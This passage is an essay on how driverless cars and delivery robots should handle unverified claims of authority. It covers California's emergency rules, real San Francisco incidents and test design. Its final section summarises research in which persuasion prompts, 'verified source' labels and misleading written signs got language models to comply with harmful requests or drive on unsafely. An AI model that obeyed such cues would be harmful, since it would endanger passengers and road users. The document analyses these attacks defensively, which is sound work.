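First responders also need confirmation that a car has accepted their order. SFMTA's December letter describes firefighters who reached an overturned vehicle and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. They could not tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they put up barriers to protect themselves and the injured. An earlier draft of the rules required an indicator visible from outside the car, but the DMV dropped it after companies objected. That was probably a mistake, since a light could reassure a whole crew at once, while a voice link requires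 a separate call for each car.

### The emergency area message

Section 38751 also lets an official tell a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area. The official sends an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the place by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary means, and sets how long the restriction lasts. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

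The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction. The section sets no deadline for the cars to leave, which makes sense because traffic can block them. The cars must still obey, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company may face permit restrictions or suspension if its cars violate the restricted area.

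The restriction ends when its time runs out, unless an official extends it. The California DMV's first draft would have kept it in place until the agency that issued it cleared it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that SFMTA objected because clearing messages would take up dispatchers' time, and that the DMV changed the rule to match the statute. Another advantage of an automatic end is that a false message eventually expires even if nobody notices it.

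False messages are a serious possibility because the law says little about proving who sent one. Its definition of an emergency response official includes, but is "not limited to", dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. Messages can be sent by "commonly available communication methods", which seem to include ordinary phone calls and email. The two-minute deadline has no exception for messages the company doubts. The DMV separately makes companies certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". That should help against a hacker who sends commands to a car, but it may not help against a convincing impostor who phones the company's staff.

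When an official gives notice of wanting to send these messages, the law gives the company 30 business days to provide the information needed to begin. The company could use that time to contact the agency through a published number, issue each dispatch centre its own signing key, and agree on who may use it. Software could then check a message almost instantly, leaving the rest of the two minutes for directing the fleet. If the company starts checking identity only when a message arrives, a busy switchboard could use up the whole two minutes.

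Some genuine messages will still come from officials who never enrolled. If the request is to close a block for an hour, a company can reasonably obey immediately and call the agency afterwards, because a false message would do little harm. The company should call the agency immediately about a request to clear half a city, while the fleet begins to comply, because a false message would misdirect hundreds of cars.

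### The notice of noncompliance

If a driverless car disobeys an officer or breaks another traffic rule, police in California can now send its manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous.

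In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a spokesman explains that the DMV reviews each notice and can restrict or suspend the company's permit if it does not correct the problem. SFMTA feared that officers would issue too few notices, partly because the form relies on a written narrative and an officer may need remote help to open a locked compartment and leave the notice inside.

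A company judged mainly by these notices would also have a reason to make its cars more obedient but little reason to make them harder to fool. A police officer can report a car that ignores them, but a car that obeys an impostor may have broken no traffic rule, and no officer may be there to see it. The DMV could correct this by also collecting reports of cars that obeyed false orders.

### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

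Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a fireworks show. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove some that had stood idle too long. A witness who filmed the scene saw about 20 stuck. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service.

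Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" and had brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quoting the San Francisco Chronicle). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo, but *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) notes that more people than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars. The robotaxis very probably made a bad jam worse, but did not cause it alone.

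It is unclear whether anybody used the new emergency message that night. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* says nobody did, but cites no official for this. It also wrongly treats the two minutes as a deadline for clearing the area, so its account of the law should be read with caution. ABC7's report does not mention a message.

An early message might have kept more robotaxis out of the Presidio. Once the roads had jammed, the cars would still have been there even if the company had met the two-minute deadline. The loss of phone service was a separate problem. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless vehicles, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. That fits Waymo's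 February figure of about 70 on duty worldwide.

The city acted earlier for Fleet Week in October. Officials banned Waymo pickups and drop-offs in parts of the Marina and near Fisherman's Wharf, and closed much of the Embarcadero to Waymo's cars, according to Barmann (2026) in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. The city could not easily have used the emergency message, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, and Fleet Week is scheduled in advance. Planning ahead also gives the company days to check that a request really came from the city.

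### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Remote assistance had already run short in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for the answer. On an ordinary day this precaution causes little delay, because dark lights are rare and the answer usually comes promptly.

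The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand after the remaining stops, of which there were at most 63. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders moved.

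The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the confirmation problem, because Waymo says they include ordinary traffic jams and cars waiting behind other vehicles. Waymo did not say in the filing how many happened at dark lights. The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no waiting times, so outsiders can't work out how badly the staff fell behind.

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, so it can react sooner. Its staff can also now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. The second change seems more important because it reduces the number of requests, while the alert only warns staff about them.

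### When everyone asks at once

Confirmation can break down suddenly when requests arrive faster than remote assistants can answer them. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, and each needs to ask about a dark traffic light after every 10 minutes of driving. If answers were immediate, the cars would send about 80 requests a minute. Twenty assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer only 40 a minute.

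The staff can't keep up, and the queue grows until the waiting cars slow new requests. At 40 answers a minute, it takes 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once. Each car spends 10 minutes driving and 10 waiting, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment. If the blackout marking cuts requests to one per 30 minutes of driving, the cars send about 26 a minute, and the same 20 people can answer them with little delay.

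A team large enough for an ordinary day may be too small for an emergency. Cars normally get into difficulty at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet, but a power cut, an earthquake or a fireworks show gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. First responders are likely to be calling at the same time. If the people who answer the emergency line also clear the cars' requests, they may not meet the 30-second standard when first responders most need them to.

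A company should reserve some staff for first responders. If a dispatcher confirms that police have taken over a junction, the company should tell every robotaxi nearby so that none has to ask again. It should also decide in advance which requests to drop when the queue grows. It could first drop questions about whether a quiet junction is clear, but an order to open a door should always be checked, even if the wait is long.

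An attacker could also create the shortage of remote staff on purpose, by placing traffic cones around a fleet or sending it confusing signals before making a false claim. If the company relaxed its checks whenever staff were busy, that claim would be more likely to succeed.

### Letting officers move the car

When remote help is too slow, a police officer can sometimes drive the car away. In Nashville, an officer moved a Waymo car that was blocking a downtown intersection, according to a note accompanying *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. In Austin, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and other first responders after a gunman killed three people outside a bar.

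Some driverless cars have an override that lets someone on the spot move the car. California now requires companies with such cars to train police and firefighters and give them access to the override in an emergency. Police and firefighters may then immobilise the car completely or move it as the emergency demands.

The police have good reasons to want this. An officer can see that an ambulance is waiting and knows which way it needs to go, while a remote assistant may have to learn all of that through a camera. Waiting for the company's own crew can take much longer. SFMTA reported that these crews had taken as long as 90 minutes to reach cars in San Francisco, including times when several cars were obstructing emergency work.

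But the same agency was wary of relying on overrides, and complained in its letter that companies could turn police and firefighters into "valets" for broken-down cars at public expense. Officers can't do their own jobs while they are driving robotaxis away, so an override is a poor substitute for a car that moves when an officer waves.

Impostors will want the override too, and a shared code or procedure is hard to keep secret when many people need it. If 20,000 officers know it and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). An impostor who learned it could drive off with the car or stop it with a passenger trapped inside. Individual electronic keys would also leak sometimes, but the company could cancel one without retraining every officer in the state.

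Civil-liberties concerns remain even if no impostor gets in. A genuine officer could use an override to hold a passenger without good reason, or to stop the car of a former partner. An emergency message around a protest could keep people from reaching it or leave them without a ride home. These examples are hypothetical, but an identity check would not prevent them, because the official is genuine. Section 38751 limits the override to emergencies but does not require the company to record who used it or why.

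The Austin case suggests that a check need not take long. The officer was in contact with Waymo for only about a minute while moving the car, so skipping the call could have saved only part of that minute. Even that might matter to someone who is bleeding, but an override saves time mostly by avoiding the wait for a recovery crew, and it does so with or without a call.

A reasonable arrangement would keep the call and start it automatically when an officer reaches for the override. The car could limit a takeover to low speed and a short distance until the company had confirmed the officer with dispatch. The company should log every use, tell the passenger who took control, and give the records to a body independent of both the police and the company that can check for misuse.

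This arrangement has trouble when the network fails, as phone service did on 4 July. A car that gave anyone control whenever it lost its connection would be easy to rob, because a thief could jam the signal. An individual key that the car can check offline would let a real officer move it, but a recently stolen key might still work.

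## Acting while a claim is unconfirmed

While staff or software check a claim, the robot or driverless car needs an interim action, even if that is standing still. This may last anywhere from a few seconds to most of an hour. A good interim action keeps people safe, is easy to undo, and causes few problems whether or not the claimant is genuine.

### Comparing the choices

Suppose a man dressed as a police officer stops a robotaxi late at night and tells it to open its doors. A passenger is inside, and remote assistance needs two minutes to check with the police.

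| What the car does meanwhile | If the man is an officer | If the man is an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the doors | He starts work at once | He can rob or hurt the passenger |
| Drives off at speed | The car may hit him or start a chase | The passenger probably escapes |
| Stays put with the doors locked and connects him to the company | He loses two minutes | He can hold the car there and attack the windows |
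| Tells him it is moving, then drives slowly to a lit petrol station | He has to follow, and may be angry | The passenger is soon near other people, if the man lets the car go |

Opening the doors or driving off can cause irreversible harm, so the car should do neither. Staying put is probably better on a busy street, but moving is better on an empty one if the way ahead is clear.

Staying put might do 5 units of harm if the man is an officer and 20 if he isn't, so its expected harm is between 5 and 20 however likely he is to be genuine. Opening the doors might do no harm if he is an officer and 5,000 units if he isn't. The car would have to be about 99.9% sure he was an officer before opening the doors had less expected harm than staying put. If the car has a good interim action, the company can manage with a poor estimate of the probability that he is genuine.

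### Five interim actions and their exceptions

Holding still is the usual default. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods, because its designers preferred caution when the safest path was unclear. Pausing is reasonable where the car is in nobody's way, but wrong on a railway line, outside a fire station or in the only lane an ambulance can use. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said in July 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022. Some of the cars had blocked fire engines.

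Creeping aside means moving a few metres at walking pace to open a gap. Waymo's cars can already make small corrections like this. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes a robotaxi that another car left stranded in a junction as the light turned red. The robotaxi checked behind itself and backed up behind the line. Creeping is wrong when somebody is lying near the wheels or leaning on the car, or when an officer has told it to stay. An officer could easily mistake even a small movement for disobedience, so the car should announce it first. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which sets out its passenger safety plan for California's utilities regulator, lists recorded messages that its cars can play to people outside, such as "I'm planning to move but need more space. Can you back up please?"

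Pulling over clears the lane, so it suits a siren coming from behind. It is the wrong response to an officer holding traffic at a junction, because the car might have to cross the junction to reach the kerb. It is also wrong if a fire crew is working at that kerb, or if the only free space is somewhere dark and the authority of the person following the car is in doubt.

A driverless car should usually keep its doors locked during a conversation with someone making a demand at the window. Waymo has a message that asks police to come to the front window and speak to a representative. The car should unlock its doors if the passenger has collapsed, if smoke is filling the car, or if the passenger wants to leave.

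If drivers doubt that an unmarked police car behind them is genuine, police commonly advise them to slow down, switch on the hazard lights, call the emergency number and drive to a staffed or well-lit place before stopping. A robotaxi can do the same while its remote staff telephone the police. This doesn't work if the person claiming authority is standing in front of the car, and it is dangerous if a real officer is stopping traffic because the road ahead has flooded. A pavement robot moving at walking pace also needs nearly four minutes to reach a lobby 300 metres away, which is long enough for a theft.

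### People who exploit the stop

Stopping for strangers does little harm as long as few people abuse it. Jason Carr got Waymo's cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, and no actual harm resulted, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). The car drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, CarExpert reported. Some viewers thought it had stopped only because there was a pedestrian in the road, so Carr tried again from the pavement, and it still stopped. At night it stopped only some of the time, which Carscoops suggested might be because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

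Carr suspected that the car took him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, it was right to stop at first, since a car that ignored hand-held signs would endanger road crews. The weakness is that Carr could keep it stopped for as long as he stood there.

In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group wanted to block an expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services and told its followers to choose empty cars. WMHT's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes two masked people putting a cone on one car, which sat still with its orange side lights flashing. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports that a car stays stopped until somebody removes the cone, and that the group had stopped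 cars this way dozens of times.

Protesters needed little effort to stop robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets. Mission Local (2023) followed four cyclists who met at about 9:30 one evening and reached their third and last car at 10:40. If ten such groups went out on the same night, and each car waited half an hour for help, 30 cars would stand in traffic for a total of 15 hours. Cars stopped this way can block buses and emergency vehicles, which is what the protesters complained robotaxis did.

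The cars with cones placed on them couldn't lift the cones off, and driving with an obstructed view would have been dangerous. Better judgement about authority would not have freed them, since no road crew closes a street by putting a cone on a car. The quickest remedy might be a recorded message asking a passer-by to remove the cone.

The man in Denver used cones differently. Tangermann recounts that he stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo car, took cones from the boot and set them around it. He also threw eggs at the cars, sometimes without leaving his own. Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks after it began service there in September 2026, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The company put its cleaning costs at about $2,000, or roughly $67 an attack if that covers all 30. It also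 lost fares while the cars were out of service.

The Corolla blocked the way ahead and the cones closed the other ways out. A human driver would have seen where the cones came from and backed out between them. The driverless car's cameras presumably recorded the motorist placing them, so its software could treat cones that a lone motorist has just put around a single car as weak evidence of a road closure. But police also set out cones in a hurry after a crash, sometimes around cars that have already stopped. It is safer for the car to ask remote assistance, then back out slowly if the assistant sees no crash, no crew and nobody behind.

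Making the cars less responsive to cones in general would be a mistake. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade describes a ride on Highway 101 in which his robotaxi drove through construction-zone cones and then sped up. That error could kill a road worker, whereas the Denver attacks mostly caused Waymo delays and extra cleaning.

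### Passengers held inside

Blocking a car is much more serious when someone is inside. Fulop, a passenger, described one attack in The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). A man enraged by the self-driving car hammered on its windows, tried the locked doors and said he wanted to kill the people inside. The passengers called the emergency number and Waymo, which told them it would not direct the car away if someone was standing near it. The Autopian reported that the attack lasted six minutes. Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

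On 9 May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo car at a stoplight in San Francisco with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, one of them grabbed the bumper and the car stayed where it was, while remote support declined Watson's request to move it. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Barmann recounts that Watson told the San Francisco Chronicle this went on for about ten minutes and that he could not honk the horn. Waymo had told the regulator in January that riders could honk from the in-car screen or the app. Perhaps his car lacked the feature, or he couldn't find it during the attack.

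The Autopian asks whether a robotaxi may endanger attackers to protect its passengers, as the law of self-defence sometimes allows a person to do. There is a strong case that it should not. Software that would push through a person it had classified as an attacker would sooner or later do the same to a frightened pedestrian or a real police officer, and a passenger who could order it to do so could use the car as a weapon.

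But a car doesn't have to hit anyone to get away. Someone beside a door is near the car but not in its path, so the rule Fulop heard is probably too strict. If the road behind is clear, the car could sound its horn, warn people to stand back and reverse at walking pace, stopping if anyone steps behind it. This might injure an attacker's feet, but that risk seems acceptable when he is breaking a window to reach a passenger. Reversing would not have helped Watson if the second man was standing behind the car.

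Waymo's remote staff can move a car themselves only in very limited circumstances, such as shifting it from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only very slowly over a very short distance. There should be a similar exception for when a passenger is being attacked. Otherwise, a caller who asks for the car to be moved may reach staff who can't move it.

Passengers should always be able to get out, however the car has classified the person outside. Waymo gives them a button that makes the car look for a safe place to pull over. The button does nothing if the car is already surrounded, and Fulop judged it unsafe to run. An open door disables the self-driving system, so a passenger who panics and tries the door may lose the chance to drive away. The car should briefly explain this, tell the passenger whether anyone has confirmed the claim made by the person outside, and let the passenger decide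 whether to leave.

### The delivery robot and the police tape

On 13 September 2022 a Serve Robotics delivery robot crossed police tape outside Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where officers were responding to a reported shooting that later proved to be a hoax. William Gude, who filmed the robot, told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that it kept trying to get round the tape until a bystander, a cameraman, lifted the tape. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* describes the same footage differently, saying the robot pauses at the tape and goes through as the cameraman raises it.

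Serve called the incident human error, saying the robot's human supervisor had believed somebody was waving it through. The company told Vice that it already had a rule to reroute rather than cross barrier tape. A cameraman has no power to open a police cordon, so the supervisor's decision to proceed was wrongful deference on the robot's behalf.

Waiting at the tape was the right interim action, and at worst it would have made someone's lunch late. In the video a passer-by asks, "what if there's a bomb?", a fair question about a closed box rolling towards police officers. The supervisor could have asked the officers through a loudspeaker or turned the robot round. Serve could also have built its rule into the controls, so that crossing tape needed a second person's approval. That would delay the robot when a real officer lifts the tape, but a delivery can usually wait.

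### Time limits and calls for help

A vehicle that stops because of an unconfirmed claim needs a limit on how long it waits. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two stopped Waymo cars at a junction for 50 minutes before calling the police. A company might have the car contact remote assistance after 15 seconds, have staff call the police after two minutes, and send a roadside crew after five. These figures are illustrative, and the limits should be shorter when the car is blocking a lane.

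When the time runs out, the car should get more help rather than treat itself as released. If it always drove off after two minutes, a prankster would learn to repeat his signal every 90 seconds to keep it there. The permissions table allows a car held only by a bystander or a T-shirt to leave sooner.

Short limits also produce more calls, which can overwhelm remote staff when many cars stop at once. The people who respond have to work together. Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* describes an earlier incident and reports the reaction of Bryant Walker Smith, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of South Carolina. He was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put so the roadside crew could take over, and he saw poor coordination between the car, the remote staff and the crew. Once a crew is on its way, the car should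 stop trying to solve the problem by itself unless somebody is in danger.

A safety rule can give attackers another way to keep a car from moving. When Waymo's cars detect that someone has interfered with their sensors, they stop or stay stopped and alert Waymo's staff. This is sensible when a car's sensors are blocked, but The Star describes a man who disabled a stopped self-driving car in 2024 by covering its sensors while passengers were inside. If the car is occupied, Waymo should treat such an alert as a possible attack and speak to the passengers immediately.

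Waymo can also route the rest of its fleet away once one car meets an unplanned closure. This protects the other cars, but anyone with a few cones could then keep Waymo's cars off a street. The diversion should therefore expire unless somebody confirms the closure.

### Remembering repeat offenders

The Denver attacks make a good case for memory, since the police believed that one man was responsible. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that they had photographs, video and his car's registration, but that by 3 December prosecutors were still unsure whether they could charge him. The district attorney's office had reasoned that without damage there was no crime. If the law does little to deter him, a fleet that recognised his car could at least keep its distance and alert staff early.

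However, his number plate doesn't reliably identify the driver, because the Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers. If his reputation were tied to the plate, it would pass to the next person who rented the car.

Face recognition would let the fleet track the man from car to car, but the fleet would have to scan everyone it passed. If its cameras saw a million faces a day and wrongly matched one in 100,000 to him, they would raise ten false alarms a day, while he attacked a car only about once every two or three days. Safe Street Rebel was already calling robotaxis a "surveillance nightmare" in 2023, and Serve gave the Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots that year, according to 404 Media. Victims may not benefit from the recordings either. Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on him, and the company refused, saying his request lacked a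 proper legal justification.

A more limited memory would store the number plate and the pattern of behaviour for perhaps 30 days after a staff member had confirmed an attack. A match should only make the car more careful, for example by making it leave more room in front and call for help sooner. It should never make the car ignore the person, because a man who threw eggs last week may be waving today to warn of a child in the road.

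### Refusing one order like a guide dog

Guide dogs show how to refuse a single order while still cooperating. Trainers teach a dog to walk forward on command, but to disobey if a car is coming or there is a drop ahead. They call this intelligent disobedience. The dog stops or stands across its handler's path. The handler works out what is wrong and gives another command, perhaps to go left, and the dog follows it.

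A guide dog refuses only the dangerous step, and only while the danger lasts. It does not take its handler home or ignore the next command because the last one was bad. A robot that has refused an order should likewise keep listening, since the same person may next ask for something reasonable.

The comparison with a guide dog is limited because the dog refuses its own handler over a hazard it can perceive, whereas a delivery robot often has to refuse a stranger because of a rule about who may have the parcel. Unlike the dog, the robot can explain its refusal and offer an alternative.

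### A man in a reflective vest

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting in a loading bay when a man in a reflective vest walks up and says, "Open the hatch. I need to check what's in there."

The man's vest suggests he is a road worker or a guard. Neither role entitles him to the parcel, so the robot doesn't need to confirm his role. It replies, "I can't open the hatch for you, but I can move if I'm in your way."

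"You are. There's a lorry coming."

The robot rolls to the wall with its hatch shut. If there is no lorry, it has lost only a few seconds. The man follows it and says he is actually a police officer and needs the parcel now.

This is a new claim, and a police officer might have a right to the parcel, so the robot alerts remote assistance. It tells him, "My operator is calling the police to confirm that. I'll wait here with you."

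"Call my sergeant. I'll give you the number."

"Thank you, but they have to use the number they already have."

The operator reaches the police control room and asks who is at the loading bay and why. The operator will authorise the robot to open the hatch if the dispatcher confirms that an officer is there to collect the parcel, but the dispatcher has nobody at that address. "The police couldn't confirm your request, so the hatch has to stay shut," the robot says. "The company's number is printed on my side if you'd like to speak to someone."

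The man walks away. The operator reports him to the police and sends the robot in through the staffed front entrance to finish its delivery.

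## Testing whether a machine is too trusting or too stubborn

The delivery robot in the loading bay was imaginary, so its correct handling of the false police officer doesn't show how a real robot would behave. To find out what its own robots would do, a company has to send people to give them orders, some genuine and some false. Researchers have run simpler tests of this kind on language models, which many robots use to interpret instructions, and the results help companies choose what to test on a robot.

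### Naming an authority to a language model

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The team included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, known for his list of persuasion principles. In 28,000 conversations, a user asked the model for an insult or for instructions to make lidocaine, an anaesthetic. Half used one of seven persuasion principles, and the other half used matched prompts without one.

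In the test of authority, the user said someone had promised that the model would help. That person was either Andrew Ng, "a world-famous AI developer", or Jim Smith, who supposedly knew nothing about AI. The test ran each version of each request in 1,000 conversations.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason before they answer. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, they report 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances. This time the authority prompt described Marie Curie and a stranger standing nearby, and the only difference between versions was which of them asked the question.

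| Models and request | Complied without the authority | Complied with the authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: insult the user | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o mini: make lidocaine | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Three newer models: make a regulated substance | 25% | 35% |

The first two gaps probably overstate the effect of a famous name, because telling the model that Jim Smith knew nothing about AI may have made it less willing to help. Wording also mattered a great deal. Across the seven matched prompts that used no persuasion principle, the model's compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%.

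The later experiment's comparison is fairer, and its 10-point gap is too large to be chance with about 9,000 conversations on each side. However, the experiment tested only one basic way of presenting an authority. The newer models resisted better, but on a different task, so the smaller gap doesn't measure how much models improved in a year.

In the later experiment, getting the model to answer an easier, related question first worked better than invoking authority, raising compliance with the main request from 47% to 83%. A stranger could persuade a delivery robot in the same gradual way, so a tester should give each risky order both on its own and after a few harmless ones.

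The models were supposed to refuse all these requests, whoever made them. A robot, however, should sometimes obey an order from a police officer that it should refuse from a passer-by, so giving some weight to a person's role isn't necessarily a fault. The worrying part is that the models gave weight to a name that nobody had verified.

### Official labels and written signs

Language models can also defer to a label on a piece of text. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. Seven of the models each abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had gotten right without the note. Gemini-3.1-Pro did not defer to the note, so a robot maker can reduce this weakness by testing models before choosing one.

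A user who claimed to be an expert had less effect than the verified source in most of the models. The researchers also found separate patterns of internal activity for endorsements by users and by sources. In three of the models, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the pattern for users reduced it much less. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it from believing an official-looking notice. Testers should check how a robot responds to a man who says he is a police officer separately from how it responds to a placard marked "Police".

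In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) put the label inside a picture. Each picture showed a question, a student's answer that matched the model's own earlier choice, and a card with a conflicting answer. Only the card's heading changed. On the 45 questions where all three models could be compared, they chose the conflicting answer 5.4% of the time when the heading was "Alternative answer" and 24.9% when it presented the answer as the official answer key. A heading that presented it as a teacher's review had a smaller effect, and one that presented it as a fellow student's review had no reliable effect.

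The models had instructions to ignore any answer key. If a company puts its permissions table only in a robot's standing instructions, the model may likewise read the rule and still give way to an official-looking label. For orders such as opening a lid, the company should also enforce the table in ordinary software that the model cannot overrule. However, Dessai's questions were deliberately ambiguous, which probably made the models easier to sway than they would be on a question with a clear answer.

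*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Three smaller models received wrong hints attributed to people of varying expertise, and they deferred more as the apparent authority rose.

Written signs can also redirect moving machines. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of systems run by vision-language models. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. They also tested the signs on a real robotic car when another vehicle was blocking its way and the right decision was to stop.

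| Model in the robotic car | Chose to proceed, no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then told the car to proceed because of the sign. Recognising a danger is not enough if a written instruction can outweigh it.

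Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that would work, so these rates describe a determined attacker rather than the average sign on a pavement. They also tested general-purpose models that had not been hardened against such attacks, and a robotaxi company's own software may behave quite differently. Burbano and colleagues point out that the obvious defence, accepting instructions only from authenticated people, suits a household with a known list of members but fails on a public street, where a road worker unknown to the car may hold up an important sign.

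### From conversation to movement

A model's good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to a robot. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, cites work by Grover and by Sun and colleagues in which models refused a harmful instruction in chat but complied with it when controlling a robot. A company therefore can't rely on the chat scores of the model it buys, and has to test the finished machine with its cameras, controls and standing instructions in place.

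The standing instructions matter because they give the model a role. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which language models talked to each other as managers and employees, or as principals and teachers. The models in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests from their superiors. A robot whose instructions describe it as a humble assistant to everyone it meets may become too trusting for that reason alone.

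Testers also need to know what people say to a robot that refuses them. In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) asked 21 students to persuade a small social robot called Misty to break its rules, for example by saying that it loved them. Each student made three attempts in each of three scenarios, for a total of 189. The researchers sorted what the students said into five tactics: reasoning, bargaining, emotional appeals, roleplay, and a group they called gaslighting, which included insults and false claims about the robot's feelings. Reasoning was the most common, appearing in 128 attempts.

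The students believed that a language model ran the robot, but a researcher was operating it from a script. In each scenario, the robot's last reply was randomly chosen to keep or break the rule. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about how well a robot resists persuasion, but it is useful as a source of lines for actors. It also suggests that most people will argue with a robot before they insult it. None of the five tactics was a claim of official authority, probably because the students were playing users at home. A tester will need to write that part of the script from other material.

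Strangers may also get a machine to obey without using any tactic. In *Agents of Chaos*, software agents carried out non-owners' requests even when these had no evident purpose, such as a request to find a way to put a stranger's picture on the web. Tests for robots should include a few polite, pointless orders.

### Two error rates for each order

A tester needs two figures for every kind of order:

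wrongful deference rate = false orders obeyed ÷ false orders given

wrongful refusal rate = genuine orders not obeyed ÷ genuine orders given

A false order here is one from somebody who has no right to give it, including a real officer who asks for too much. Combining the two rates into one score can make a useless machine look good. Suppose a test has 900 genuine orders and 100 false ones:

| Machine | Genuine orders obeyed | False orders refused | Combined score |
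|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everyone | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Weighs each claim | 828 | 80 | 90.8% |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |

The first two machines look equally good, although one of them would hand a parcel to any thief who asked. If the test had 100 genuine orders and 900 false ones, the machine that refuses everyone would score 90%. *When Robots Say No* includes a robot that always complies as a baseline. A company should report the results of an always-obeying and an always-refusing machine beside its own.

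Averaging over different kinds of orders can also hide a high error rate for one kind. A robotaxi that obeys 20 of 1,000 false orders has a wrongful deference rate of 2%. But if 40 of those were orders to open a door, and all 20 mistakes were among them, the robotaxi opened its doors to half of the impostors who asked.

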